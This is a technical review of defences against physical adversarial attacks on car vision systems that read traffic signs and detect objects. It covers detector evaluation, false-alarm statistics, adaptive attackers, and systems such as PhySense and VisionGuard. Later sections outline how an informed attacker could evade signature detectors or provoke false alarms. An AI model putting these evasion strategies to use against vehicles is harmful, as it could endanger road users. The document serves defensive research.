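A camera normally sends out no signal, so the defender has to add a light. *Face Flashing* uses the screen of a phone held about 20 cm from the user's face. The screen flashes random colours, sometimes with a band of a second colour at a random height, while the front camera records the reflections.

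The system then makes two checks:

1. **Timing.** The screen and the camera both work through their images line by line. The software knows which part of the camera's image was being exposed when the band appeared, and estimates the band's position from the colours reflected there. A late response gives the wrong position. With a 60 Hz screen, the system tolerates a delay of about two milliseconds.
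2. **Shape.** The software divides the brightness of each point on the face by that of a reference point under the same flash. This cancels the brightness of the flash and leaves a pattern that depends on the shape and reflectance of the face. A small neural network then distinguishes real faces from flat, shiny screens.

The researchers collected 2,274 videos from 174 people. In the main test, the shape check flagged all 3,000 frames that showed a face on a screen and wrongly flagged 75 of 3,000 frames of real faces (2.5%). The reported accuracy was 98.8%.

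That test did not evaluate timing, because the researchers had turned the timing check off. The evidence for timing comes from simulated delays and an experiment in which a laptop filmed the phone and displayed the result live. The laptop's responses arrived clearly later than a mirror's. This supports the principle, but it is a much smaller test than the one for shape.

Accuracy was 99.83% for people standing still in steady indoor light and 97.33% for people walking downhill in the dark. Sunlight had little effect as long as the camera did not face the sun. Movement mattered more, and the most violent shaking reduced accuracy to 60%.

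*Aurora Guard* (2019) developed the idea further. It uses reflected light to estimate the depth of a face and separately checks the response to the light sequence. Its dataset has 12,000 samples of real and fake faces.

### From a face to a road sign

Active probing could be very informative on a road. Suppose a car takes one image with an extra lamp off and one with it on, then subtracts the first from the second, as in the headlight comparison for retroreflective patches. If $P$ is the light from the lamp, the results are:

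| Object in front of the car | Lamp off | Lamp on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign | $R_{\text{sign}}A$ | $R_{\text{sign}}(A+P)$ | $R_{\text{sign}}P$, the sign |
| Sign projected on a wall | $R_{\text{wall}}(A+L)$ | $R_{\text{wall}}(A+L+P)$ | $R_{\text{wall}}P$, the bare wall |
| Sign on a screen | $E+R_sA$ | $E+R_s(A+P)$ | $R_sP$, a dark panel |
| Real sign altered by a projector | $R_{\text{sign}}(A+L)$ | $R_{\text{sign}}(A+L+P)$ | $R_{\text{sign}}P$, the unaltered sign |

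The method in the last row is particularly useful because the subtraction would recover the sign as well as expose the attack. It assumes that the other light stays the same between images and that no pixel is overexposed. The patent application also suggests using a flash to check how an object is lit, but no one appears to have tested either idea on road signs.

The first difficulty is range, because light from a small source weakens with the square of distance. A phone screen would deliver one ten-thousandth as much light at 20 metres as at 20 cm. A strong car lamp of 10,000 candela, a unit of brightness in a given direction, would deliver 25 lux at 20 metres and about 6 lux at 40 metres. At 20 metres, that adds 21% to an ambient level of 120 lux, which is easy to measure. In sunshine of 18,000 lux, it adds only 0.14%, or about 0.2 levels to a pixel value of 150. Averaging thousands of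 pixels could in principle reveal this change, but a thin cloud could change the daylight by more.

Real signs are retroreflective, which makes the task easier. When the lamp is close to the camera, a sign returns far more light to the camera than an ordinary wall or a screen does, so a weak response would be suspicious. The difference would be smaller for worn signs and at oblique angles.

The car's movement is a smaller problem. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car travels 46 cm between frames, so a sign 20 metres away that appears about 75 pixels wide grows by nearly two pixels. Without careful alignment of the two frames, the edges of the letters would appear in the difference image even if the lamp had no effect.

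The two-millisecond limit is harder to apply to a car. Light reaches a sign 20 metres away and returns in 0.13 microseconds, so distance causes no meaningful delay. But if the software compares whole frames, an attacker has up to 33 milliseconds to respond, which is enough time for a 60 Hz projector, since it can change its picture in 17. Meeting the limit would require pulsing the lamp within a frame, so that it lights only some rows. Images of real signs would then have stripes, which the car would have to remove before reading the signs.

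Flashing visible light at traffic could also distract other drivers. A near-infrared lamp would avoid this, but an infrared cut filter would block its reflection. The car could detect the reflection with a separate infrared camera and keep the filter on the camera that reads signs.

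## Evaluating the detector and setting its alarm threshold

A published error rate is measured on the scenes the researchers photographed, but a carmaker needs to know how many attacks a detector will catch on ordinary roads and how often it will raise a false alarm. Harmless signs vastly outnumber attacked ones, so most of the work goes into measuring the false alarm rate.

### Deciding what counts as one test

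Developers can score a detector per image region, per frame or per approach to a sign. The colour check by Kühr and colleagues examines each overexposed region separately, so a street with ten bright lamps gives it ten chances to raise a false alarm in every frame. Most of the other detectors examine one cropped sign per frame. A driver, however, experiences a whole approach, during which the car records the sign in dozens of frames and either raises an alarm or doesn't.

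A detector's error rate per frame can differ greatly from its error rate per approach to a sign. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h first detects a sign from 30 metres away and takes 30 frames per second. It records the sign about 65 times. GhostBuster, the stripe detector by Guo and colleagues, wrongly flagged 1.5% of real clean images. If errors in different frames were independent and one flagged frame triggered an alarm, 63% of harmless approaches would produce a false alarm ($1 - 0.985^{65}$). If errors always affected either every frame of an approach or none, the figure would be 1.5%. A developer can't tell from the rate per frame which of these is closer to the truth.

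For the final result, it is best to score each approach to a sign as a whole, because the car acts once per sign. This also lets developers count late alarms as misses. Braking gently from 50 km/h takes about 32 metres, so an alarm 10 metres before an altered stop sign comes too late, even if the detector then flags every remaining frame.

Developers should also report detection rates separately for attacks that made the car misread the sign and attacks that didn't. Otherwise, a detector could score well by catching bright, crude attacks that wouldn't have caused a misreading.

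### Recording attacks and their controls

Each attack needs a matching recording of the unaltered sign from the same position and in the same light. It also needs a control, which is an object or light of the same size that lacks the property the attack depends on.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, show how much a control can change a result. They designed printed decals to hide vehicles from overhead cameras and tested them mostly in computer-generated aerial images. As a control, they placed an ordinary design of the same size on the same vehicles and subtracted its success rate from the adversarial decal's.

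Against four object detectors, the adversarial decals succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases and the ordinary design in 1.1% to 4.9%. Against one of them, FCOS, one adversarial decal succeeded in 5.3% of cases and the ordinary design in 4.9%, so almost any object on the roof would have worked nearly as well. The paper attributes between half and nine tenths of the decals' success to an object simply being there, although its figures for another detector, Faster R-CNN, imply only a little over a third. The pattern mattered much more against some models that label every pixel. Against one of these, the adversarial decal scored 76.8% and the ordinary design 17.3%.

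Shrestha and colleagues point out that tests of defences need the same control. Without it, researchers may credit a defence with stopping an effect that comes partly from covering the object. For a detector that relies on a physical signature, a control also shows whether the signature is really what triggers the alarm:

| Attack | Control | What the control checks |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared laser spot | Spot of the same size and colour from an ordinary infrared lamp | Whether speckle matters |
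| Rotating infrared display | Same display with the LEDs off, then with white LEDs | Whether infrared colour matters |
| Flickering lamp | Steady lamp of the same average brightness | Whether stripes matter |
| Projected pattern | Even light of the same average brightness | Whether the pattern matters |
| Printed patch | Ordinary sticker of the same size | Whether the patch differs from harmless stickers |

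Kühr and colleagues ran the first half of the control for the rotating display. White LEDs would be a harder test of their detector because they too would overexpose part of the image.

### Harmless scenes that resemble attacks

A developer needs two separate collections of harmless scenes: a random sample of ordinary driving, to estimate the false positive rate on the road, and a set of deliberately difficult scenes, to find out what causes false alarms. A false positive rate calculated from a mixture of the two would not describe either collection.

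The difficult collection should include at least these:

| Harmless scene | What it may imitate | Variations to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | Overexposed spots, polarised light | Low sun in front of and behind the car, clean and dirty windscreens |
| Wet or worn signs | Speckle, extra shapes, uneven headlight return | Rain, dew, frost, scratches, peeling film |
| LED street lamps and electronic signs | Stripes, screens | Several dimming levels and exposure times |
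| Tail lights | Stripes, coloured light on a sign | Queues of traffic beside a sign at night |
| Infrared illuminators | False colour | Lamps for security and number-plate cameras, at several wavelengths |
| Other cars' lidar | False colour, possibly speckle | Parked and moving cars, several lidar models |

Lidar is an especially difficult case because it is a laser. Many car lidars work at around 905 nm, which an unfiltered silicon sensor can record, so another car could put infrared laser light on a road sign. The pulses last billionths of a second and the beam keeps moving, so the light may be too faint to notice in a normal exposure. Lidars at 1,550 nm should cause no false colour, because silicon does not respond to that wavelength. Neither Sato and colleagues nor Kühr and colleagues report testing their detectors near a working lidar.

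Developers should record attacks in these conditions too, because rain on the windscreen might hide the signature of a real attack as well as cause false alarms.

### Choosing the threshold on separate data

Developers should split the recordings into development and test groups by place, so that every frame of a given sign goes into the same group. If they split by frame, neighbouring frames from one drive can end up in both groups, and the detector will be tested on near copies of images it was tuned on.

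The first group is for building the detector, the second for setting its threshold, and the third for testing it once. Zimmer and colleagues instead used the same images to set and test the thresholds of their shape-counting detector. For the stationary camera, they also report an equal error rate of about 2%, meaning that at one threshold the detector misses about 2% of attacks and falsely flags about 2% of harmless images. This rate is convenient for comparing detectors, but its threshold is a poor choice for an alarm because it gives the two kinds of error equal weight even though harmless signs are far more common.

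It is better to start from the number of false alarms that people would tolerate. Suppose a car passes 100 signs a day and its maker accepts one false alarm a year. The detector may then flag one harmless approach in 36,500. Showing that it meets this target takes a lot of data. If a test of $n$ independent approaches produces no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

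A limit of one in 36,500 therefore requires about 110,000 harmless approaches with no false alarms. A manufacturer could collect them by running the detector in cars already on the road and recording its alarms without letting them affect the car.

The final test should use places, camera models and weather that the developers did not use earlier. For example, they could hold out every recording from one city, one camera model and all foggy days. They should report results for each condition separately, because a detector can fail whenever it rains and still have a low average error rate. Some detectors, such as the colour checks, need calibration for each sensor, and the test should include that step. The developers should calibrate the new camera on a few images, fix the settings and then run the test. If they change the threshold after seeing the results, they need new test data.

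### How much 75 images can tell

In daylight, the speckle detector by Sato and colleagues caught 72 of 75 attacks and falsely flagged 2 of 75 harmless images. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1, calculates it as

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

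where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of images and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 72 of 75 attacks caught | 96% | 88.9% to 98.6% |
| 2 of 75 harmless images flagged | 2.7% | 0.7% to 9.2% |

The true positive rate is fairly well established for these conditions, but the false positive rate is uncertain because the top of its interval is more than 12 times the bottom.

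Even these intervals are too narrow if some of the images resemble each other. The formula assumes 75 independent tests, but two frames from the same drive share the sign, the light, the camera and often the error. If $n$ images come in groups of $m$, and errors within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the images contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

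Suppose the 75 images of each kind came from 15 drives, with five images per drive and a correlation of 0.5 within each drive. Each set would then provide only as much information as 25 independent images. The interval for the detection rate would widen to 80% to 99%, and the interval for the false-alarm rate to 0.4% to 18%.

The effect is much larger for video. Kühr and colleagues recorded 30-second clips. At 30 frames per second, each clip would hold about 900 frames, so their roughly 27,000 harmless images would come from about 30 clips. If frames from the same clip had a correlation of only 0.1, those images would provide about as much information as 300 independent ones. The two false alarms are still a good result, but they don't establish a false positive rate below one in 10,000 on the road.

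Shrestha and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole vehicles. They repeatedly draw vehicles at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculate the success rate each time, and take the interval from the spread of the results. Their 2,534 test images show only three vehicles, so one resample in nine contains the same vehicle three times. The intervals are therefore wide, and more images of the same three vehicles would hardly narrow them.

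Their physical test shows the same problem on a smaller scale. They photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, and none of the 21 attacks in the relevant range of simulated heights succeeded. The formula for zero events puts the upper limit on the success rate at 13.3%. But the 21 pairs of photographs came from only seven camera positions, and if pairs from the same position always gave the same result, the limit would be 35%. The simulated success rate was 12.1%, below both limits, so the physical test can't show that the decals work less well in print.

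### Why most alarms would be false

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \times \pi}{\text{TPR} \times \pi + \text{FPR} \times (1-\pi)}$$

TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate and $\pi$ is the share of signs under attack. Nobody has measured $\pi$, so suppose it is one in 100,000. Among 100,000 signs, the speckle detector would on average catch 0.96 attacks and raise 2,667 false alarms, so about one alarm in 2,800 would be real.

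This figure is uncertain because the false positive rate is uncertain. At the bottom of the rate's 95% interval, about one alarm in 770 would be real, and at the top, one in 9,600. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would make almost no difference. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

A detector with a lower true positive rate can therefore be more useful. In the daytime stop sign test, the colour check by Kühr and colleagues caught 79% of attacked images and raised two false alarms in 27,000 images. If its false alarm rate were the same on the road, about one alarm in ten would be real.

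### Waiting for several frames

A car can reduce false alarms by waiting until the detector has flagged several frames. The detector flags 96% of attacked images and 2.7% of harmless ones, so one flagged frame makes an attack 36 times as likely relative to a harmless sign. If errors are independent from frame to frame, three flagged frames in a row multiply the odds by about 47,000.

Independence is unrealistic, though. An orange roadworks sign may set off the speckle detector in every frame. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the false alarms come from signs like this and the rest are random:

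| Alarm rule | Attacks caught | False alarms per 100,000 signs, independent errors | False alarms per 100,000 signs, a tenth persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 96% | 2,667 | 2,667 |
| Three out of three | 88.5% | 1.9 | 268 |
| Three out of five | 99.9% | 18 | 280 |

With independent errors, about one alarm in three is real under the strictest rule, and one in 19 under the three-out-of-five rule. With the persistent errors, the figures fall to about one in 300 and one in 280. Waiting for more frames can't improve these figures much, because the 267 problem signs per 100,000 will trigger an alarm however long the car waits. The only remedy is to find what these signs have in common and change the detector.

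Missed attacks can persist in the same way. The detector may miss a laser spot in every frame if the spot is too overexposed to show its false colour, so the 99.9% in the table is optimistic.

Spacing the frames out should make their errors less alike. At 50 km/h, the car travels less than two metres over five successive frames, so the sign hardly changes between them. If the frames are taken four metres apart, the sign appears at different sizes and angles, and a patch of glare may have moved off it by the last frame. The car must travel 16 metres to collect these five frames, which leaves less room to respond.

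*Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* offers some support for combining frames. The study added 13 kinds of artificial camera failure to three public sets of sign images and found that neural networks handled these failures significantly better when they classified a sequence of frames instead of a single one. The support is indirect because the study tested sign recognition under camera faults, not attack detection.

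### How the published tests compare

The table covers the main defences against light that alters a real sign.

| Defence | Test size | Attacks | Cameras | Light | Movement | Informed attacker in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle and colour, Sato and colleagues | 150 attacked and 150 harmless images | Real | One | Day and night | Stationary and up to 13 km/h | No |
| Shape counting, Zimmer and colleagues | 1,558 attacked and 530 harmless images | Real | Mostly one | About 1,000 lux | Stationary and up to 30 km/h | No |
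| Colour around bright spots, Kühr and colleagues | More than 180,000 images, about 27,000 of them harmless | Real | One | Indoors by day, and night | No separate result for driving | No |
| Stripe detection, Guo and colleagues | 160 images in the synthetic test, number of real images not given | Simulated and real | One | Day | Mostly about 10 km/h | No |
| Rotating polarising filter, Zhang and colleagues | 27 laboratory scenes and three road scenes | Real | One make | Mostly a dark laboratory | Not on a vehicle | No |

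A small test can be more informative than a large one if it covers more conditions. Kühr and colleagues have by far the most images, but all come from one sensor and none were taken in bright daylight, because the rotating display does not work in it. Sato and colleagues used only 300 images, but these cover day, night and a moving car outdoors.

The abbreviation FPR, which usually means false-positive rate, stands for "functionality-preserving rate" in Zhang and colleagues' paper. This is the share of correctly read scenes that stay correct with the filter in place, so their FPR of 100% is a perfect score.

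Nassi and colleagues tested their phantom detector, which looks for projected signs where no real sign exists, on 5,108 images, more than most of these tests used. Domeke and colleagues tested their check for pulsed light on 756 simulated cases. No test in either group comes close to the 110,000 independent harmless approaches needed to support a target of one false alarm a year.

### What the car should do after an alarm

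The right threshold also depends on what an alarm makes the car do. If $p$ is the probability that an alarm is real, a response is worthwhile when

$$p\,H > (1-p)\,C$$

where $H$ is the harm that the response prevents in a real attack and $C$ is the cost of responding to a false alarm. With one real alarm in 2,800, the harm prevented has to be about 2,800 times the cost. Saving the images for later inspection easily meets this condition. Braking hard in traffic probably doesn't.

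The simplest response to an alarm is to ignore the sign. This can be reasonable for a speed limit if the car keeps to the lower of the old and new limits, but it is dangerous for a stop sign. If the alarm is false, the car discards a correct reading, and if it is real, the car behaves as though a hiding attack had succeeded.

Restoring the sign, as GhostBuster does, keeps some of the information, but the car should check the restored reading against something else.

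The car could check the camera's reading against a map, but Guo and colleagues note that detailed maps are expensive to build and update, may not cover rural areas, and can miss signs put up for roadworks or special events. Zimmer and colleagues also expect a car to brake if it reads 20 km/h where its map lists 80, in which case the attacker has still changed the car's behaviour. An alarm gives the car a reason to trust the map over the camera. But the car should be careful where there are signs of roadworks, because a real temporary limit would also contradict the map.

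A second camera is often a better check, because it records the sign as it is now. Guo and colleagues expect their stripe attack to fail on a camera with a different exposure, focal length or sensor size. They also point out that, for traffic lights, Baidu's Apollo gives priority to a telephoto camera and uses a wide-angle one as a backup, so an attacker can concentrate on the telephoto camera. After an alarm, the system could give priority to the wide-angle camera for the affected object. Two cameras of the same model offer much less protection, since both may record the same false colour or stripes.

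Slowing down gives the car time to collect more frames and makes most mistakes less harmful. Lifting off the accelerator delays the trip by a few seconds, while sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. A sensible system would respond in stages. It would keep watching after one flagged frame, and after several it would compare the reading with a second camera and the map. If they disagreed or were unavailable, it would slow gently, follow the more cautious reading and alert the driver if there is one.

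### When the attacker wants an alarm

An attacker may find it easier to set off the detector than to fool the recognition model. An infrared lamp without a pattern did not fool the classifier in tests by Zimmer and colleagues, but a detector of false colour could still flag the sign. If the car then ignored the sign, the attacker would have hidden it without an adversarial pattern. If the car braked, the attacker could disrupt traffic on a whole road.

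If alarms are frequent, drivers may also stop paying attention to them over time, and a manufacturer may raise the threshold or switch the detector off. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly provoking false alarms before a real attack.

A car can limit the damage by treating an alarm as a reason to seek more evidence, not as proof that the sign is wrong. If two different cameras and the map all agree on a stop sign, the car should stop even if the detector has raised an alarm. Limiting how sharply the car may brake in response to an alarm alone would also give attackers less reason to provoke one. If many cars report alarms at the same sign, the manufacturer can ask someone to inspect it, which would help whether the cause is an attacker, a badly placed security lamp or a worn sign.

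The evaluation should include a separate category for scenes in which the signature is present but the recognition model reads the sign correctly. Developers should record both whether the alarm sounds and what the car does in these scenes, because a detector that flags all of them may be working as designed while the car's response to the alarm makes the road less safe.

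## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

The published tests of the speckle, shape-counting, false-colour, stripe and polarisation defences all used attacks designed only to fool a recognition model. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, can search the attacks that fool the model for one that the detector misses.

Knowing the detector can help an attacker a lot, even without a new kind of attack. The detection rate of Kühr and colleagues' false-colour check ranged from 55% to 99%. Against an attacker who has read the paper, the check should be judged by the lowest detection rate at which the attack still works. That rate could be well below 55%, since nobody chose the tested displays for their ability to avoid detection.

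### The attacker's problem

An adaptive attacker has to solve this problem:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[L(f(I(a,v)),\,y)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(M(a,v)) < \tau$$

Here $a$ is whatever the attacker adds to the scene, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of physically possible additions. The attacker can't control the viewing conditions $v$, such as distance and daylight, so the attack has to work on average over them ($\mathbb{E}_v$). $I$ is the camera's image, $f$ is the recognition model, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. $M$ is what the detector measures, $D$ is the score it calculates, and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. The attacker has to keep the score below $\tau$ under the conditions the car meets.

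A digital attacker can make almost any small change to the pixels, so $\mathcal{P}$ hardly restricts them. A physical signature is useful only if $\mathcal{P}$ contains few or no attacks that both fool the model and pass the detector.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker's light has to change a sign's pixel values by 40 levels to cause an error, and leaves a trace half as strong as the change. The weakest working attack leaves a trace of 20, so a detector with a threshold of 12 catches it. If the attacker finds a light source whose trace is only a fifth as strong as the change, the same attack leaves a trace of 8 and passes. In general, if the trace is $k$ times the change and an error requires a change of at least $s_0$, the attacker can pass whenever

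$$k\,s_0 < \tau$$

The detector's designer needs physical constraints to keep $k$ high for every source the attacker could use, but a test with one source measures $k$ only for that source.

### What happened to earlier detectors

Researchers first learned from digital attacks how misleading ordinary tests can be. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its design and training method but not its exact parameters.

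One of the detectors was a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra output label for attacks. It caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it. The attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time, and the average size of the change to the image rose only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

Carlini and Wagner needed few new techniques to attack the ten detectors. For a defence with a separate detection network, they combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra label for "attack", then ran an existing attack on it. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

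Defence papers then began to include adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences, most of which had passed such a test, and defeated every one. Many papers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had used an attack that maximised a quantity that did not track the attack's success.

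The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers, and often targeted only the one or two components that mattered. No single attack worked against all 13 defences, so a standard set of attacks can't replace an attack designed for the specific defence.

The speckle detector raises an alarm only when it finds both a suspicious colour and fine grain, so an adaptive attacker can evade it by removing either one. If either feature were enough to raise an alarm, the attacker would have to remove both, but every orange roadworks sign might then cause a false alarm.

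*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about printed patches. It compared 11 defences on 94,000 images, using 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the existing defences. The defences that held up relatively well used complex or randomised models, or relied on properties common to all patches. The results for this last group are somewhat encouraging for physical signatures, which also rely on properties that attacks share, but the benchmark did not test signatures of light.

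The benchmark also showed that a defence's accuracy at finding patches poorly predicted how well it protected the object detector. The detector's average precision on the attacked object was a much better predictor. A test should therefore record what the vision system recognises as well as whether an alarm sounded.

### Which signature detectors have faced an adaptive attacker

Sato and colleagues knew about this problem when they proposed the speckle detector. They divided patch defences into certified ones, which come with a mathematical guarantee, and empirical ones, which rely on test results. They left empirical defences out of their evaluation because adaptive attacks generally defeat them. After finding that the certified defence PatchCleanser failed on traffic signs, they proposed their detector, which is empirical, but did not test it against an adaptive attacker. The omission is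 understandable because they presented the detector as a proof of concept, but their reason for excluding other empirical defences applies to it too.

The other signature detectors have no such test either, but a few related defences do, including the wavelet method of Zhang, Chang et al. and *Face Flashing*, whose laptop experiment tested an obvious move for an informed attacker.

Unpublished code makes independent tests harder. Zimmer and colleagues could not run the speckle detector against their infrared attack, or two other defences whose code was either unavailable to them or impossible to extend to a new attack.

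### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an adversarial image is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems.

Suppose a detector labels a clean image correctly and is robust up to a distance $\epsilon$. This means that for any altered image within $\epsilon$ of the clean one, it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$:

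1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, accept the label.
2. If it rejects the image, search every image within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

If the attacker changed the image by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search must find something, because the clean image is within range. Whatever it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the clean image, so the detector's label for it must be correct. By the same geometry, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

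The search would take far too long to run, so nobody can use this classifier in practice. Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One paper reported 75% robust accuracy for its detector at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier at the time reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Weak tests are a likelier explanation than 12 unnoticed breakthroughs, and stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

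The proof does not cover patches because it requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two images is never greater than the total distance through a third. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it changes, does not satisfy this. For example, one small patch can turn image A into image B, and another in the opposite corner can turn B into C, but no single small patch can turn A into C.

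The theorem still applies when a detector receives a measurement in addition to the image, but its consequences are less surprising. If the detector receives a separate infrared reading, the classifier built from that detector receives it too. That classifier might well be very robust, because it could subtract the infrared before reading the sign. In a car with one filtered and one unfiltered camera, for example, the filtered camera can already read the sign correctly. Detection and classification are still about equally hard, but both are much easier than with the image alone.

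An extra measurement helps against an attacker who knows the detector only if the attacker can't change it independently of the image. Infrared light that alters the image from a camera without an infrared filter must also reach a nearby infrared sensor that views the same sign. Polarisation gives less protection, because an attacker can change it without changing what an ordinary camera records. Detectors that look for speckle or false colour take no extra measurement, so they depend entirely on limits to what the attacker's equipment can do to the image.

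### Four ways to respond to a detector

An attacker can weaken the trace until it falls below the detector's threshold. In Carlini and Wagner's digital tests, the attacker gave up very little by doing this. In the physical world, it may lower the attack's success rate or restrict the attack to certain distances and lighting conditions. The loss can also depend on the attacker's goal. In simulations by Zimmer and colleagues, simplifying the infrared pattern hurt attacks aimed at a particular wrong label far more than attacks meant only to hide the sign.

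An attacker can also hide the trace among harmless causes. A detector that ignores the flicker of street lamps or the colour of roadworks signs, to avoid false alarms, will also ignore an attack that looks the same. However, the attacker must then work where such a cause is present, which may rule out the most dangerous junctions. No one appears to have measured how well this works against a detector of light. The nearest evidence comes from the 2025 patch benchmark, which covers naturalistic patches, designed to look like ordinary pictures. Defences struggled with these patches because of how they were distributed in the data. Researchers had commonly blamed the patches' fine detail. Data with more varied patches improved existing defences by 15.09% in average precision. A developer can similarly collect more of the harmless scenes that resemble attacks.

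Imitating the measurement that the detector expects is usually harder, because the attacker must know what the detector measures and control it separately from the perturbation. This may take extra equipment and careful alignment. The polarising projector that fooled glass-finding software and the simulated MEC-Patch materials, chosen for both their colour and their heat emission, suggest that this is feasible for some measurements, but neither was tested against an attack detector. Random active probing makes imitation harder still. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists a related suggestion from Carlini and Wagner, that randomness in a defence can force the attacker to make larger changes.

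The attacker can also change the medium, so that the trace never appears. This response has the best evidence from real scenes, because incoherent infrared lamps can fool sign recognition without producing strong speckle. The attacker mainly loses range, or invisibility when switching from infrared to visible light. The loss is often moderate, and to increase it a manufacturer has to cover the other media as well, because improving the original detector has no effect on it.

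### Requiring several things to be consistent

An attack is harder if the scene has to pass several checks at once. PhySense and VisionGuard, both presented at the ACM CCS security conference in 2024, take this approach. They look for contradictions between what a model recognises and how objects or the car behave, so they do not depend on the trace left by a particular attack medium.

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, an earlier system that checks whether an object's movement fits its label. It is meant for systems that detect and track objects. If a model labels something a person but its bounding box moves and changes size like a car's, the label is suspicious.

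PhySense adds more evidence. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, designed it to work in these steps:

1. Estimate each object's position and size in three dimensions, and track its speed and acceleration.
2. Sample eight small regions of the object and describe their texture.
3. Identify the object's behaviour, such as turning right, and its interactions, such as following another car.
4. Find the set of labels that best fits all this evidence for every object in the scene together.
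5. Raise an alarm if a label differs from the recognition model's, and suggest the new label as a correction.

A patch might make a recognition model label a car as a pedestrian, but the car is still several metres long and moves with the traffic. To pass PhySense, the attacker would have to change enough of this evidence over many frames.

Yu and colleagues tested it on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and on scenes from the Carla driving simulator. It detected between 99.65% and 100% of the objects that attacks had caused the model to mislabel, and gave the right label for at least 98%. It raised no false alarms on KITTI, but wrongly flagged about 5% of objects on nuScenes and Carla. In many of its errors it confused cars with trucks, which may not change how the car should drive.

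Yu and colleagues also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours and tested printed, displayed and projected attacks on other vehicles. They report results similar to those on the datasets, with a slight drop when something blocked part of the view.

To see how much each kind of evidence contributed, Yu and colleagues removed one at a time and retrained the system:

| Evidence removed | Mislabelled objects corrected |
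|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Interactions | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

All four help, but they are not independent, because size, behaviour and interactions all rely on the three-dimensional estimate in the first step. An attack that distorted this estimate could corrupt all three at once. This might do more damage than removing them, because the system would be using false evidence instead of none.

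Yu and colleagues tested PhySense against attackers who knew about it. They concluded that it made attacks significantly harder but was "not bulletproof". The detection rates above come from attacks that did not target PhySense, so they don't measure its performance against an adaptive attacker.

PhySense also covers only cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. Zimmer and colleagues argue that checks of texture, behaviour and interactions would not work for traffic signs, because signs have similar textures, stay in place and generally don't interact with other objects. For example, a 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign can be identical in everything PhySense measures.

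### Checking the car's own movement

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does cover signs. It relies on the observation that physical attacks tend to work in some frames and fail in others. If a stop sign keeps appearing and disappearing, the car may begin to brake, stop braking and begin again. *VisionGuard* looks for this irregular movement using satellite positioning and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation.

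VisionGuard makes two predictions of the car's motion, one for the next moment and one for a longer period. If the actual motion differs too much from both, VisionGuard enters a warning state and starts adding up the differences. It reports an attack if the total exceeds a threshold before the warning period ends. VisionGuard needs this warning period because a car that brakes for a real stop sign also changes its motion suddenly.

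In simulation, VisionGuard detected every attack, both in ten clear-weather runs of each attack type and in nine varied scenes that included rain, fog and twilight. In 30 runs with a small vehicle on a campus road, it flagged every altered sign. Its false alarm rate was zero for harmless signs on the left and 3.3% for those on the right. Heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road also caused false alarms, because they made the recognition model itself unreliable.

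Monitoring the car lets VisionGuard detect attacks that PercepGuard misses. PercepGuard detected all the attacks of one misclassification type but none of the hiding attacks based on the *SLAP* pattern, because a hidden sign leaves no object to track. VisionGuard detected both types, but it took an average of 6.5 seconds to detect the hiding attack in ten-second runs. It can detect an attack only after the car reacts to the false readings, which may be too late at a junction.

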